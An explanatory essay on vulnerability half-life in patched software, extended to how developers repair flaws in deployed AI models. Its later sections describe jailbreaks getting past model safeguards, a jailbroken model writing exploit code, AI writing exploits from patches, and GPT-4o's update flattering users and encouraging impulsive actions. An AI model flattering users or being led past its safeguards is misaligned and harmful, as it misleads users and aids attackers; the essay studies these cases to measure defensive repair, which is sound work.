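# Vulnerability half-life and the repair of flaws in deployed AI models

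## What Eschelbeck measured

The half-life of a vulnerability is the time it takes for the number of systems with a given security flaw to fall by half. Gerhard Eschelbeck, then chief technology officer of the security company Qualys, published the measure in 2003 to show how long organisations take to remove a software flaw from their machines once it is public. If 1,000 machines have the flaw on the day it is announced and 500 still have it 30 days later, the half-life is 30 days.

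A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner or maker meant to prevent. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Remediation is the whole process of repair, from learning of a flaw to putting the fix in place on the affected system. AI models also have vulnerabilities, and how they are repaired depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and people use it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, so copies end up on machines outside the developer's control. Open-weight models share a basic difficulty with the ordinary software Eschelbeck studied, because the maker can publish a fix but someone else has to put it in place.

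Repair of ordinary software has three stages. The maker learns of the flaw, the maker releases a fix, and the owners of the affected machines install it. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) divided the sequence further, with a separate state for when someone automates the exploit and people with little skill can start using it. They also explained that installation is slow because news of a patch takes time to spread and cautious organisations test it first in case it breaks something else. Some owners delay installing it, and some never do. One of their cases was phf, a faulty program that came with common web servers. Its discoverer made the flaw public in February 1996, and instructions for correcting it followed within weeks. Reported break-ins rose sharply only in August and continued until November 1998.

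In SC Media's *Know your facts … it’s all in the research*, Eschelbeck defined half-life as the time enterprises take to remedy half of their vulnerable systems. It mainly measures how long enterprises take to install patches. It excludes the time before a flaw is discovered and usually the time the maker spends on the patch.

### The 2003 study

Eschelbeck presented the research on 30 July 2003 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The data came from QualysGuard, a service that probes a customer's machines over the network and checks them against a database of known flaws. Qualys (2003) reported that 1.5 million scans over 18 months had turned up 1.24 million vulnerabilities. From these Eschelbeck derived four "Laws of Vulnerabilities":

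- Half-life: critical vulnerabilities have a half-life of 30 days, and the figure doubles with lowering degrees of severity.
- Prevalence: new vulnerabilities replace half of the most widespread critical ones each year.
- Persistence: some vulnerabilities have an unlimited lifespan.
- Exploitation: for 80 percent of vulnerabilities, an exploit is available within 60 days of the announcement.

Six weeks later Eschelbeck repeated the laws in sworn testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. The transcript, the House Committee on Government Reform's *Worm and Virus Defense* (2003), describes the 30 days as "an average", a qualification that later retellings tend to omit. Individual flaws could fade much faster or more slowly.

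Eschelbeck meant the halving to repeat. Owners patch half of the vulnerable systems in the first 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on, as Eschelbeck explained to CRN's *Some Vulnerabilities Never Ever Go Away*. If N₀ machines are vulnerable at the start and the half-life is h days, the number still vulnerable after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h).

If 1,000 machines have a flaw with a half-life of 30 days, 500 remain unpatched after one month, 250 after two and 125 after three. Owners repair about 2.3 percent of the remaining machines each day. For a less severe flaw with a half-life of 60 days, about 350 machines would remain unpatched after three months. Eschelbeck attributed the difference to companies first patching the flaws they consider most serious.

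According to the formula, a quarter of the machines are still vulnerable on day 60, and by then attackers have a working exploit for four out of five flaws. Eschelbeck had expected a shorter half-life and challenged the industry to cut it to between 15 and 20 days within a year.

Flaws persisted because machines were set up without the latest patches. Computer support departments keep copies of a standard hard drive so that they can restore a laptop quickly, and often nobody updates the copy. Eschelbeck suggested in *Security flaws under the microscope* (Brandt, 2003) that reinstalling from it brings the old flaws back. *Black Hat* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the flaw behind Code Red, a 2001 worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine), had been growing more common for over a year. Eschelbeck blamed companies that put new servers online without the patch. The number of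 vulnerable machines can therefore rise as well as fall, and the half-life reflects the net change.

### External and internal systems

The 30-day figure from 2003 applied mostly to external systems, such as web servers that face the internet directly, because QualysGuard could at first scan only those. Qualys later added a scanning device that customers place inside their own network, which produced a second figure for internal systems. In March 2004, the company still cited 30 days in *Yankee Group Defines Dynamic Best Practices in Vulnerability Management* (2004), now based on more than three million scans. In July, Eschelbeck announced new figures from 6.5 million scans: 21 days for external systems and 62 for internal ones. Qualys' press release, *Findings Based on Analysis of More Than 6.5 Million Device Scans* (2004), reported that companies took 62 days "to patch their internal systems",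 but half of those systems were still vulnerable on day 62.

In techpartner.news' *Perimeter security up but internals still vulnerable*, Eschelbeck gave two reasons why companies took so much longer to patch internal systems. People see the perimeter as more exposed, so they start patching there. The perimeter also has fewer systems to patch, perhaps 50 compared with 50,000 inside. A year later, in InformationWeek's *Enterprises Patching Faster Than Ever, But Still Not Fast Enough*, Eschelbeck conceded that the risk is higher on external machines. Patching the perimeter first was therefore sensible, but it left many internal machines vulnerable to worms that got past the perimeter.

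By November 2005 the half-life was 19 days for external systems and 48 for internal ones. Owners also installed patches 18 percent faster when the maker released them on a fixed schedule, as Microsoft had begun to do. Qualys credited these schedules with much of the year's improvement. White and Irwin were more cautious in *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*, noting that many makers had no schedule yet and that better automated tools, better notification and more attention to patching generally could explain part of the gain.

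Qualys' paper *The Laws of Vulnerabilities* (February 2006) gives the fullest account of the research. It covers just over 40 million scans between September 2002 and January 2006, which produced some 45 million detections of 1,595 distinct critical vulnerabilities. A critical vulnerability was one that could give an attacker full control of the system or access to highly sensitive information, and Qualys rated these 4 or 5, the top two levels on its scale. The category included faulty code, backdoors, malware and configuration errors, so the half-life reflects remediation by deleting malicious programs or changing settings as well as by patching.

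The four laws had become six. Half-life now had its two figures, and prevalence and persistence were unchanged. Under a new law of focus, 10 percent of critical vulnerabilities cause 90 percent of the exposure. A law of exposure replaced the old 60-day figure and stated that 80 percent of exploits were available within the first half-life. The law of exploitation now concerned damage, and stated that automated attacks did nearly all of their damage in the first 15 days of an outbreak. An outbreak could start weeks after the flaw was announced, so comparing those 15 days with the 19-day half-life does not show that the damage was over before owners had repaired half of their external machines.

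### The 2009 update

Wolfgang Kandek, by then chief technology officer of Qualys, repeated the analysis using only 2008 data in *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (Kandek, 2009). He drew on 104 million scans by about 3,500 organisations and found a half-life of 29.5 days for critical vulnerabilities. The half-life was 21 days for services, 23 for finance, 24 for wholesale and retail, 38 for health care and 51 for manufacturing. Kandek also found that some systems never receive the patch.

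| Announced | Scans | External systems | Internal systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 1.5 million | 30 days | no figure |
| July 2004 | 6.5 million | 21 days | 62 days |
| November 2005 | 32 million | 19 days | 48 days |
| July 2009 | 104 million | 29.5 days (combined) | 29.5 days (combined) |

External patching appeared to have slipped back to its 2003 level. Kandek put the 2004 figure at roughly 30 days too, which matches what Qualys was saying in March of that year but not the split figures of July. Kandek saw no obvious improvement but warned that a direct comparison was difficult. Researchers had disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities in 2008 as in 2004, and their attention had moved from servers to desktop programs such as Adobe Reader and Apple QuickTime, which administrators neglected. Against that, tools for automatic patching had matured. Administrators may have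 been working much faster in 2008 but had more to do.

The slow patching of Adobe Reader indicates how much the mix of programs matters. Two months after Adobe patched a critical flaw in March 2009, more than 80 percent of the systems in Kandek's data still needed that patch. At a steady rate of repair, this would mean a half-life of at least six months.

The mix of machines had also changed. Of the 104 million scans, 82 million ran inside customers' networks, where patching had always been slower. The combined figure of 29.5 days could therefore be a marked improvement on the 48 days of 2005, but Kandek published no separate figures for internal and external systems, so there is no way to tell.

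### How far the figures can be trusted

All of the data came from users of Qualys' product. For the 2006 paper, about 70 percent came from enterprise scans and 30 percent from trials of QualysGuard. An organisation that pays for regular scans, or even tries one, probably cares more about security than most. Tech Monitor (2004) raised this objection, and Eschelbeck, speaking at Black Hat, considered the wider internet more dangerous. The true half-life across all machines was therefore probably longer than the published one.

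Qualys also had a product to sell. The 2006 paper ends with advice to keep using an automated system "like QualysGuard" and a promise that this will shorten half-lives. The company chose what to publish, from data that outsiders could not check. Its commercial interest does not make the numbers wrong, and several of them were good news about customers' progress.

A more technical weakness is that Qualys did not follow individual machines. To protect customers' anonymity, it kept "simple counters" during scans and added them up each day, according to its *Updated Research of the Largest Base of Real-World Vulnerability Data Reveals Half-Life* (2009). A falling count may mean that owners installed the patch, that they scrapped the machines, or that a large customer cancelled its subscription. The counts also depend on the amount of scanning. When researchers found a way to detect Conficker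 worm infections remotely, in March 2009, Qualys' scan volume grew sixfold as customers checked their networks. Unless analysts correct for such a surge, it looks like an outbreak of new vulnerabilities. The 2006 paper describes its own calculations only as "standard statistical techniques".

The totals run to millions, but the curve for a single flaw could rest on very few detections. The example that drew most attention in 2003 was the flaw that the Slammer worm exploited, which seemed to be making a comeback. According to Brandt, the scans had detected it more than 30 times in the first week of February, five times in a week in late March and 22 times in a week in late June. Old, unpatched laptops in a single department could account for the difference between those weeks.

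Sources also differ on when to start counting. Kandek (2009), in *Qualys CTO Wolfgang Kandek Presents Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0 at Infosecurity Europe*, counted from the first advisory, whereas White and Irwin read Eschelbeck's figures as days since the patch's release. This usually makes no difference, because makers tend to announce a flaw and its patch together, but it matters when attacks begin before a patch is available. Observers saw attacks on a flaw in the way Windows handled WMF image files on 26 December 2005, and Microsoft released the patch on 5 January 2006. For such a flaw, a count from the first advisory can include days when no owner could patch.

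Some of the published numbers contradict each other, mostly those on prevalence. According to the abstract of the 2009 paper, 60 percent of the top 20 vulnerabilities remained on the list over the year, but according to the body, 12 of the 20 were replaced. The body is almost certainly right, since Kandek had announced three months earlier that 60 percent were replaced. The 2006 paper's table of the most critical vulnerabilities in January 2005 includes two Windows flaws that, by the paper's own dates, became public only in July and August of that year. These errors don't directly affect the half-life, but they suggest that nobody checked the papers very closely.

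The word "law" is therefore too strong. A radioactive isotope has a fixed half-life because each atom has the same constant chance of decaying, whereas the repair of an office computer depends on budgets, staff and the fear of breaking something. Qualys' figure for external systems fell by a third in little more than two years, and in 2008 manufacturers took more than twice as long as service companies. Eschelbeck's laws are regularities in one company's data, and the 30-day figure cannot be carried over to other software, let alone to AI models. Kandek recommended that organisations use the averages as a benchmark, by measuring their own half-life and comparing it with that of Qualys' other customers.

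## Why one half-life does not describe the whole curve

Eschelbeck expected the halving to repeat month after month, and later scan data made it possible to check. A graph of S(t), the share of systems still vulnerable after t days, is a survival curve. Eschelbeck's formula, written for shares, is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

With a half-life of 30 days, about 0.8 percent of the systems should still be vulnerable after seven months.

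Kandek found in 2009 that even critical vulnerabilities levelled off with 5 to 10 percent of systems unrepaired, while Qualys had expected less than 1 percent. Critical Microsoft flaws from the first four months of 2008 all settled at about 7 percent, nine times the share given by the half-life formula. The systems that remain unrepaired long after most owners have finished form the long tail of the curve.

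### The long tail

Kandek's main example was the flaw behind the Slammer worm. Microsoft issued patches for the flaw, which was in its SQL Server database, in 2002, and Slammer spread in 2003. Six years later, sensors run by the security company TippingPoint still detected more than 70,000 infected machines. The level had held steady for a year, and some of the infections were new.

Some of these systems run old applications that would stop working after an update. Their owners have to rely on mitigation, such as intrusion prevention, which makes a flaw harder to use without removing it. Others are forgotten machines that the security staff don't know exist. The flaw also returns when someone sets up a new machine from an old copy of the software, as Eschelbeck had already noticed.

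Even a patched machine can become vulnerable again. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tracked ten common programs on 8.4 million Windows machines and found that one machine often held several copies of the same flawed code. A printer driver, for example, may install an old version of Adobe Reader so that the user can open the manual. The owner patches the main copy without knowing that the old one is there.

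The simplest way to allow for a tail is to add a floor c, the share of systems that stay vulnerable indefinitely:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × 2^(−t/h).

Here h is the half-life of the repairable systems only. With a floor of 7 percent and h = 30 days, the vulnerable share of the whole population takes 33 days to halve, and 7.7 percent of all systems are still vulnerable after seven months. Over the first month alone, the curve is hard to distinguish from pure decay.

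Forgotten machines produce a floor because nobody ever repairs them. Reinstalling software from copies that still have the flaw can produce the same curve, even if owners eventually repair every machine. If r newly vulnerable machines appear each day and the half-life is h days, the count settles at r × h / ln 2, where arrivals balance repairs. In a company that started with 1,000 vulnerable machines and has a half-life of 30 days, fewer than two arrivals a day are enough to hold the count at 70. This company needs to update the copies from which it installs, since searching for lost computers would do little to lower the count.

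### The curve for 2025

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) now provides much better data. It includes survival curves that Qualys prepared for the telecommunications company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The curves cover the KEV catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Qualys counted instances, each being one vulnerability on one machine, including unrepaired ones. The latest cycle, from November 2024 to October 2025, contains 527 million instances.

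The half-life implied by any two points on a curve is (t₂ − t₁) × ln 2 / ln(S₁/S₂). Between days 7 and 28, for example, the share fell from 68.1 to 35.0 percent, which gives a half-life of 21 × 0.693 / 0.666, or about 22 days.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open | Half-life implied since the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.1% | |
| 28 | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 20.6% | 82 days |
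| 182 | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 9.0% | 317 days |

A constant half-life describes the first month well. Qualys' counts for day 0 imply a half-life of 21 days in the first week, almost the same as in the next three weeks. After that, it greatly underestimates how many instances stay open. If the 22-day half-life had continued, fewer than 5,000 of the 527 million instances would have been open after a year, but 47 million were.

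Besides a floor, the formula has to allow for systems that owners do repair, but much more slowly. If 9 percent of instances were beyond repair and the rest followed the pace of the first month, about 11 percent would have been open on day 91, but the true figure was nearly twice that. In a separate analysis of 52 prominent vulnerabilities, Qualys found that the median time to close a flaw on desktop and other client machines was consistently under 14 days. For a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs network equipment, it was 232 days. Staff can patch a laptop overnight, but patching a router may mean taking an office offline, so they wait for an approved maintenance window.

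Suppose a company has 800 office computers with a half-life of 14 days and 200 pieces of network equipment with a half-life of 232 days. The share still vulnerable would be 38 percent on day 28, 16 percent on day 91, 12 percent on day 182 and 7 percent on day 364. This is close to the real curve, even though the example has no floor and each group's half-life stays constant. The overall half-life lengthens because most of the office computers are soon repaired, leaving mostly network equipment. One year of data therefore cannot show whether the last 9 percent are beyond repair or are just being repaired very slowly.

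Qualys takes the more pessimistic view, because the curve fell only from 9.7 to 9.0 percent between days 280 and 364. Part of that flatness may come from the data's cutoff. When Qualys published the analysis in May 2026, vulnerabilities that CISA had listed late in the cycle had been observed for far less than 280 days. If their open instances stayed in the count, the curve would look flatter than it really was.

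Repair can also speed up again, which a formula with a fixed rate cannot reproduce. Nappa and colleagues found that patching of a 2011 flaw in Adobe's Flash Player slowed after an initial rush, then picked up around day 43, shortly after a surge of attacks.

The 2025 figures were worse than those for the previous cycle, when 27.0 percent of instances were open on day 28 and 5.1 percent on day 364. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the change to volume. The number of instances rose by 78 percent in a year while the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, so in Abbasi's view defenders worked as fast as before but had more to do. The volume did grow, but the nine-day median is weak evidence that defenders kept up their speed, because it leaves out every instance still open. Qualys rejects measures of this kind in its own appendix for the same reason.

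### Which median, and from which day

Verizon's headline figure for the median time to patch a KEV vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. But the curve that Qualys supplied to Verizon passes the halfway mark at about day 17.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 13,000 organisations had fully remediated only 26 percent of KEV vulnerabilities, whereas Qualys found 91 percent of instances closed. The two figures appear to count different things. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026) adds that 16 percent were unremediated. That leaves 58 percent partly remediated, which makes sense only if Verizon counts a vulnerability as fully remediated when an organisation has removed it from every affected machine. Under that definition, a company that has patched a vulnerability on 95 of its 100 affected machines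 has closed 95 percent of the instances but has not fully remediated the vulnerability.

On this reading, the 43 days run until an organisation patches its last machine, and they must describe only the organisations that got that far. Fewer than half of the cases (26 percent) were complete, so the median for all cases would lie beyond the end of the data. The 43-day figure is therefore not a half-life, though it is useful to a manager who wants to know how long a finished job takes.

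The curve also depends on the day the count starts. Seven days after CISA listed a flaw, 68.1 percent of the 2025 instances were still open, compared with 60.2 percent seven days after a scanner first detected the flaw on the machine. Among closed instances, the median time to closure was 13 days from listing and 9 from detection. If a company first scans a machine 30 days after the listing and patches it nine days later, the repair took nine days from detection but 39 from listing. Counting from detection is fairer to the staff, but the time from listing is a better measure of the danger because the machine was vulnerable all along.

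Qualys proposes counting exposure from the first attack, because attackers can use a flaw before it becomes public. They were using a flaw in the file compression program WinRAR 110 days before it became public in 2023, and the average organisation then took 137 days to repair it. The exposure lasted 137 days counted from the day the flaw became public, or 247 days counted from the first attack.

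### Cumulative exposure

Two organisations can have the same half-life and very different tails. The area under the curve captures the difference. It is the sum of the number of vulnerable machines on each day, measured in machine-days. Four hundred machines that stay vulnerable for one day contribute 400 machine-days, but they contribute 40,000 if they stay vulnerable for 100 days. Qualys calls this quantity "Risk Mass".

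For pure decay from N machines, the total area is

N × h / ln 2.

If 1,000 vulnerable machines are repaired with a half-life of 30 days, their total exposure levels off at about 43,300 machine-days. If 7 percent of them stay unrepaired, the other 930 contribute about 40,300 machine-days in total, while the unrepaired 70 add 25,550 every year. Those 70 account for nearly all the exposure in the second year, and the total grows without limit as long as they stay unrepaired.

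Qualys' worked example is Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. Attackers were using the flaw for 30 days before it became public, which adds up to 12,000 machine-days of exposure before anyone could respond. The first 23 days of repair added 6,200, and the machines still unpatched added another 14,600 over the following year. Half of the machines had the patch by about day 18. If the number of unpatched machines had kept halving every 18 days, the exposure after disclosure would have been roughly 10,400 machine-days, half of what Qualys counted.

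The measure treats every day as equally dangerous, but a vulnerable machine is in more danger during a worm outbreak than in a quiet month. Still, attackers keep targeting old flaws. According to Zafran, Verizon classed 48 percent of KEV vulnerabilities as under near-continuous attack, and four-fifths of those dated from before 2024.

### Repair compared with attack

How much a long half-life matters depends on how soon attackers have a working exploit. Nappa and colleagues studied this using five years of data from Symantec's security products. For 54 vulnerabilities, they could date the first record of an exploit. By that date, owners had patched a median of at most 14 percent of the vulnerable machines. The true share was probably lower, because exploits tend to circulate before anyone records them. Across all the vulnerabilities in the study, the median time to patch half of the machines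 was 45 days.

Attackers have since become faster by at least one measure. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, calculates the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack for vulnerabilities that attackers used. This mean fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, then to minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. A negative number means the first attack came before the patch, on average.

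A few very early attacks can lower a mean a lot, so the mean of minus seven days does not describe a typical vulnerability. If attackers use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. Qualys' group of 52 vulnerabilities includes a real case of early attack, a Windows flaw that attackers used for 182 days before its disclosure. Attackers used half of that group before disclosure, but Qualys chose vulnerabilities with complete attack histories, which tend to be the famous ones.

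In *SoK*, a survey from November, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured the time to attack in public records and found no noticeable change. For vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay between publication and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share listed on or before the day of publication stayed between 24 and 30 percent. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), however, states that AI is accelerating attacks "from months to hours". AI systems can work that fast. *SoK* cites a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours.

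These results are compatible with Mandiant's. When the earliest attacks come even earlier, a mean falls but a median barely moves. CISA's listing date is also later than the attack that prompted it, so an attack four months before disclosure and one on the day before can look identical in this record. Mandiant's series is better for detecting a rise in attacks that precede the patch, and the survey's is better for estimating the usual delay. Neither supports the claim that AI has already cut that delay to hours. Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, and Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, as Help Net Security points out. But the survey's attack figures cover only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July 2026, so they would miss any change since then.

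Lbath and colleagues also found no noticeable change in how long software makers take to release a fix, a delay that the half-life does not include. They took 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to the makers, and counted the days from each report to the release of a fix. The yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026.

Total exposure can grow even when repair delays stay the same. Publicly recorded vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. If the new flaws are as widespread as the old ones and owners repair them no faster, total exposure more than doubles, because each flaw adds its own N × h / ln 2.

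### Automatic updating

Across all four of Qualys' cycles, organisations closed only about 40 percent of instances within a week of detecting them. Alex Pinto, lead author on Verizon's report, told reporters that patching had reached "the speed of light". If there is such a limit, it applies to organisations that test and approve each patch. Some browsers were already being updated much faster in 2009. Kandek cited research in which over 90 percent of Chrome browsers, which updated themselves without asking the user, had the latest version within 10 days of its release, a half-life of three days or less. Over 80 percent of Firefox browsers were current in the same time, but only about 40 percent of Safari browsers and 20 percent of Opera browsers were.

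Chrome patches also have a long tail. Nappa and colleagues counted every installed copy of the browser, including rarely opened ones, whereas earlier research on browser updates had usually counted browsers in active use. They found that Chrome patches typically took 15 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines and 246 days to reach 90 percent. At a constant rate, the patches would have reached 90 percent by day 50. Across the ten programs, patches reached half of the machines in 27 days for versions that updated silently, compared with 41 days for versions that needed the user's help.

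An old copy of a program can be dangerous even when nobody uses it. In one test, Nappa and colleagues used a malicious Firefox add-on to replace a file in an up-to-date copy of Adobe Reader with the same file from an old version on the same machine. They then exploited a flaw that the newer version no longer had.

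## Repairing a model that its developer hosts

The developer of a hosted model installs fixes on its own servers, and users get the new version with their next request. The wait for owners to apply a patch, which makes up most of Eschelbeck's half-life, shrinks to hours or days. Most of the remaining delay comes earlier, while the developer learns of the flaw, confirms it and prepares a fix.

Some of these flaws are ordinary software errors in the product built around the model. Others are weaknesses in the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A filter is usually a smaller AI model that reads the conversation and blocks anything that looks dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards.

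A repair begins when a user, an outside researcher or the developer's staff report a problem. The developer then tries to reproduce it. One failed attempt doesn't rule out the flaw, because many attacks work only some of the time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US officials also try variants of the attack and test it on other companies' models before they rate its severity. After that, the developer chooses a fix, tests it, deploys it and checks that the attack now fails.

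A developer that hosts its own model can fix a flaw within a day. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities and an attack that succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of the report. They were conventional software flaws that CAISI had combined with an attack on the model, so engineers could probably repair them by changing code.

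Work on safeguards took longer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, and the two teams met about once a week until August. More than a dozen reports led to product changes, better enforcement of usage policies and retrained filters. OpenAI gives no repair time for any of them, so the one-day figure may well be its fastest repair time.

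### The GPT-4o rollback

Among repairs of hosted models, the one with the best-documented dates fixed a behavioural flaw that appeared without anyone having to exploit it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The case shows how fast a developer can replace a model in a service that 500 million people use each week, but not how long it takes to stop a jailbreak.

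According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

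If OpenAI moved users at a steady pace, half of them had the old version back about 12 hours after the rollback began. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to remove it.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The delay was even longer if counted from the testers' first doubts, and no improvement in deployment would have shortened it.

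The rollback also removed any benefits of the update, which was meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written just after the rollback, describes further fixes that the company was still testing, including changes to training. A rollback can only repair a flaw that an earlier version lacks, and earlier versions are often vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

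### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

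An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Commerce Department issued the order after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and the administration failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

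Officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company replied that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The source said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

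Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds, arguing that the same standard, applied generally, would halt nearly all new releases.

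Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after more than two weeks of joint review, adds that the report came from researchers at Amazon and that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result. But it also reports that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding counts against the government's case, although the public knows of it only through Anthropic.

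To repair the flaw, Anthropic trained a better filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

Those 19 days include negotiation, so they do not measure engineering time alone. CyberScoop describes weeks of talks with the White House and the Commerce Department. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 had already gone back to more than 100 US companies and agencies the week before, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove,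 2026). Since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, that decision probably depended on who the users were. Anthropic does not say when the new filter was ready, so it may have taken a few days or most of the 19.

The public's exposure to the flaw ended much sooner. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off little more than three days after it became available, and the shutdown took hours. With a hosted model, the flaw can therefore be out of reach long before customers have a working product again. Eschelbeck did not need to measure these two times separately because owners usually keep using a machine until they patch it.

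### Speed and side effects

| Fix | Time taken | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours (GPT-4o) | Some of the problem remains |
| Restore an earlier version | About 24 hours (GPT-4o) | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Withdraw the model | Hours (Fable 5) | Every customer loses the model |
| Add or retrain a filter | Under 19 days (Fable 5, cyberattacks); several weeks (Fable 5, biology) | The filter may block harmless requests |
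| Retrain the model | No dated repair | Training can create new faults |

The three quickest fixes use something the developer already has, whereas a new filter needs examples, training and tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes updating a filter that had blocked almost every biology question since the model's release. Staff rewrote the rules on what to allow, consulted experts, prepared new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. This took "several weeks" and cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Because the aim was to let more requests through, the case indicates how long careful retraining takes when there is no emergency.

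A developer in a hurry can start with a filter that blocks far too much and narrow it later, but this inconveniences users. The filter that allowed Fable 5 to return flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the old one did. The extra computation is a smaller obstacle, since Anthropic put it at about 1 percent for a newer filter design.

Retraining changes the model more deeply but is riskier. The flattering version of GPT-4o came from further training, in which OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI had released five major updates of GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. A repair that waits for the next such update could easily take longer than Eschelbeck's 30 days.

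### Partial fixes and variants

An analyst can count a patched machine as repaired, but a new filter on a model often only lowers an attack's success rate. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker then has about an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5.

This overstates the danger in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic says that the few answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Repeated attempts also attract attention. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a broadly effective jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. A partial fix combined with monitoring can therefore be worth much more than its success rate suggests, though it mitigates the flaw rather than repairing it.

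Variants of a jailbreak are harder to deal with. A filter learns from examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and CNAS points out that no model does this perfectly. Blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both narrow and broad repairs. The company patched some of the flaws that government testers found, but it responded to one jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class. A narrow patch will look better in a table of repair times, even if testers find a working variant a week later.

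The time skilled testers need to break a model again is therefore a useful second measure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Davies's team at UK AISI needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a public attack, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. Davies credits the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. But his team had broken every model it had tried, and he expects attackers to keep improving too. According to CNAS, UK AISI needed six hours in April 2026 to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request.

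### What to count instead of machines

For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent to Eschelbeck's count is the share of requests, or of users, still served by a version with the flaw. The number of servers running the model, which may be in the thousands, is a poor guide to risk. A version here includes the filter and the system prompt as well as the model, because changing any of them can repair the flaw. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published how this share changed over time in the two cases above.

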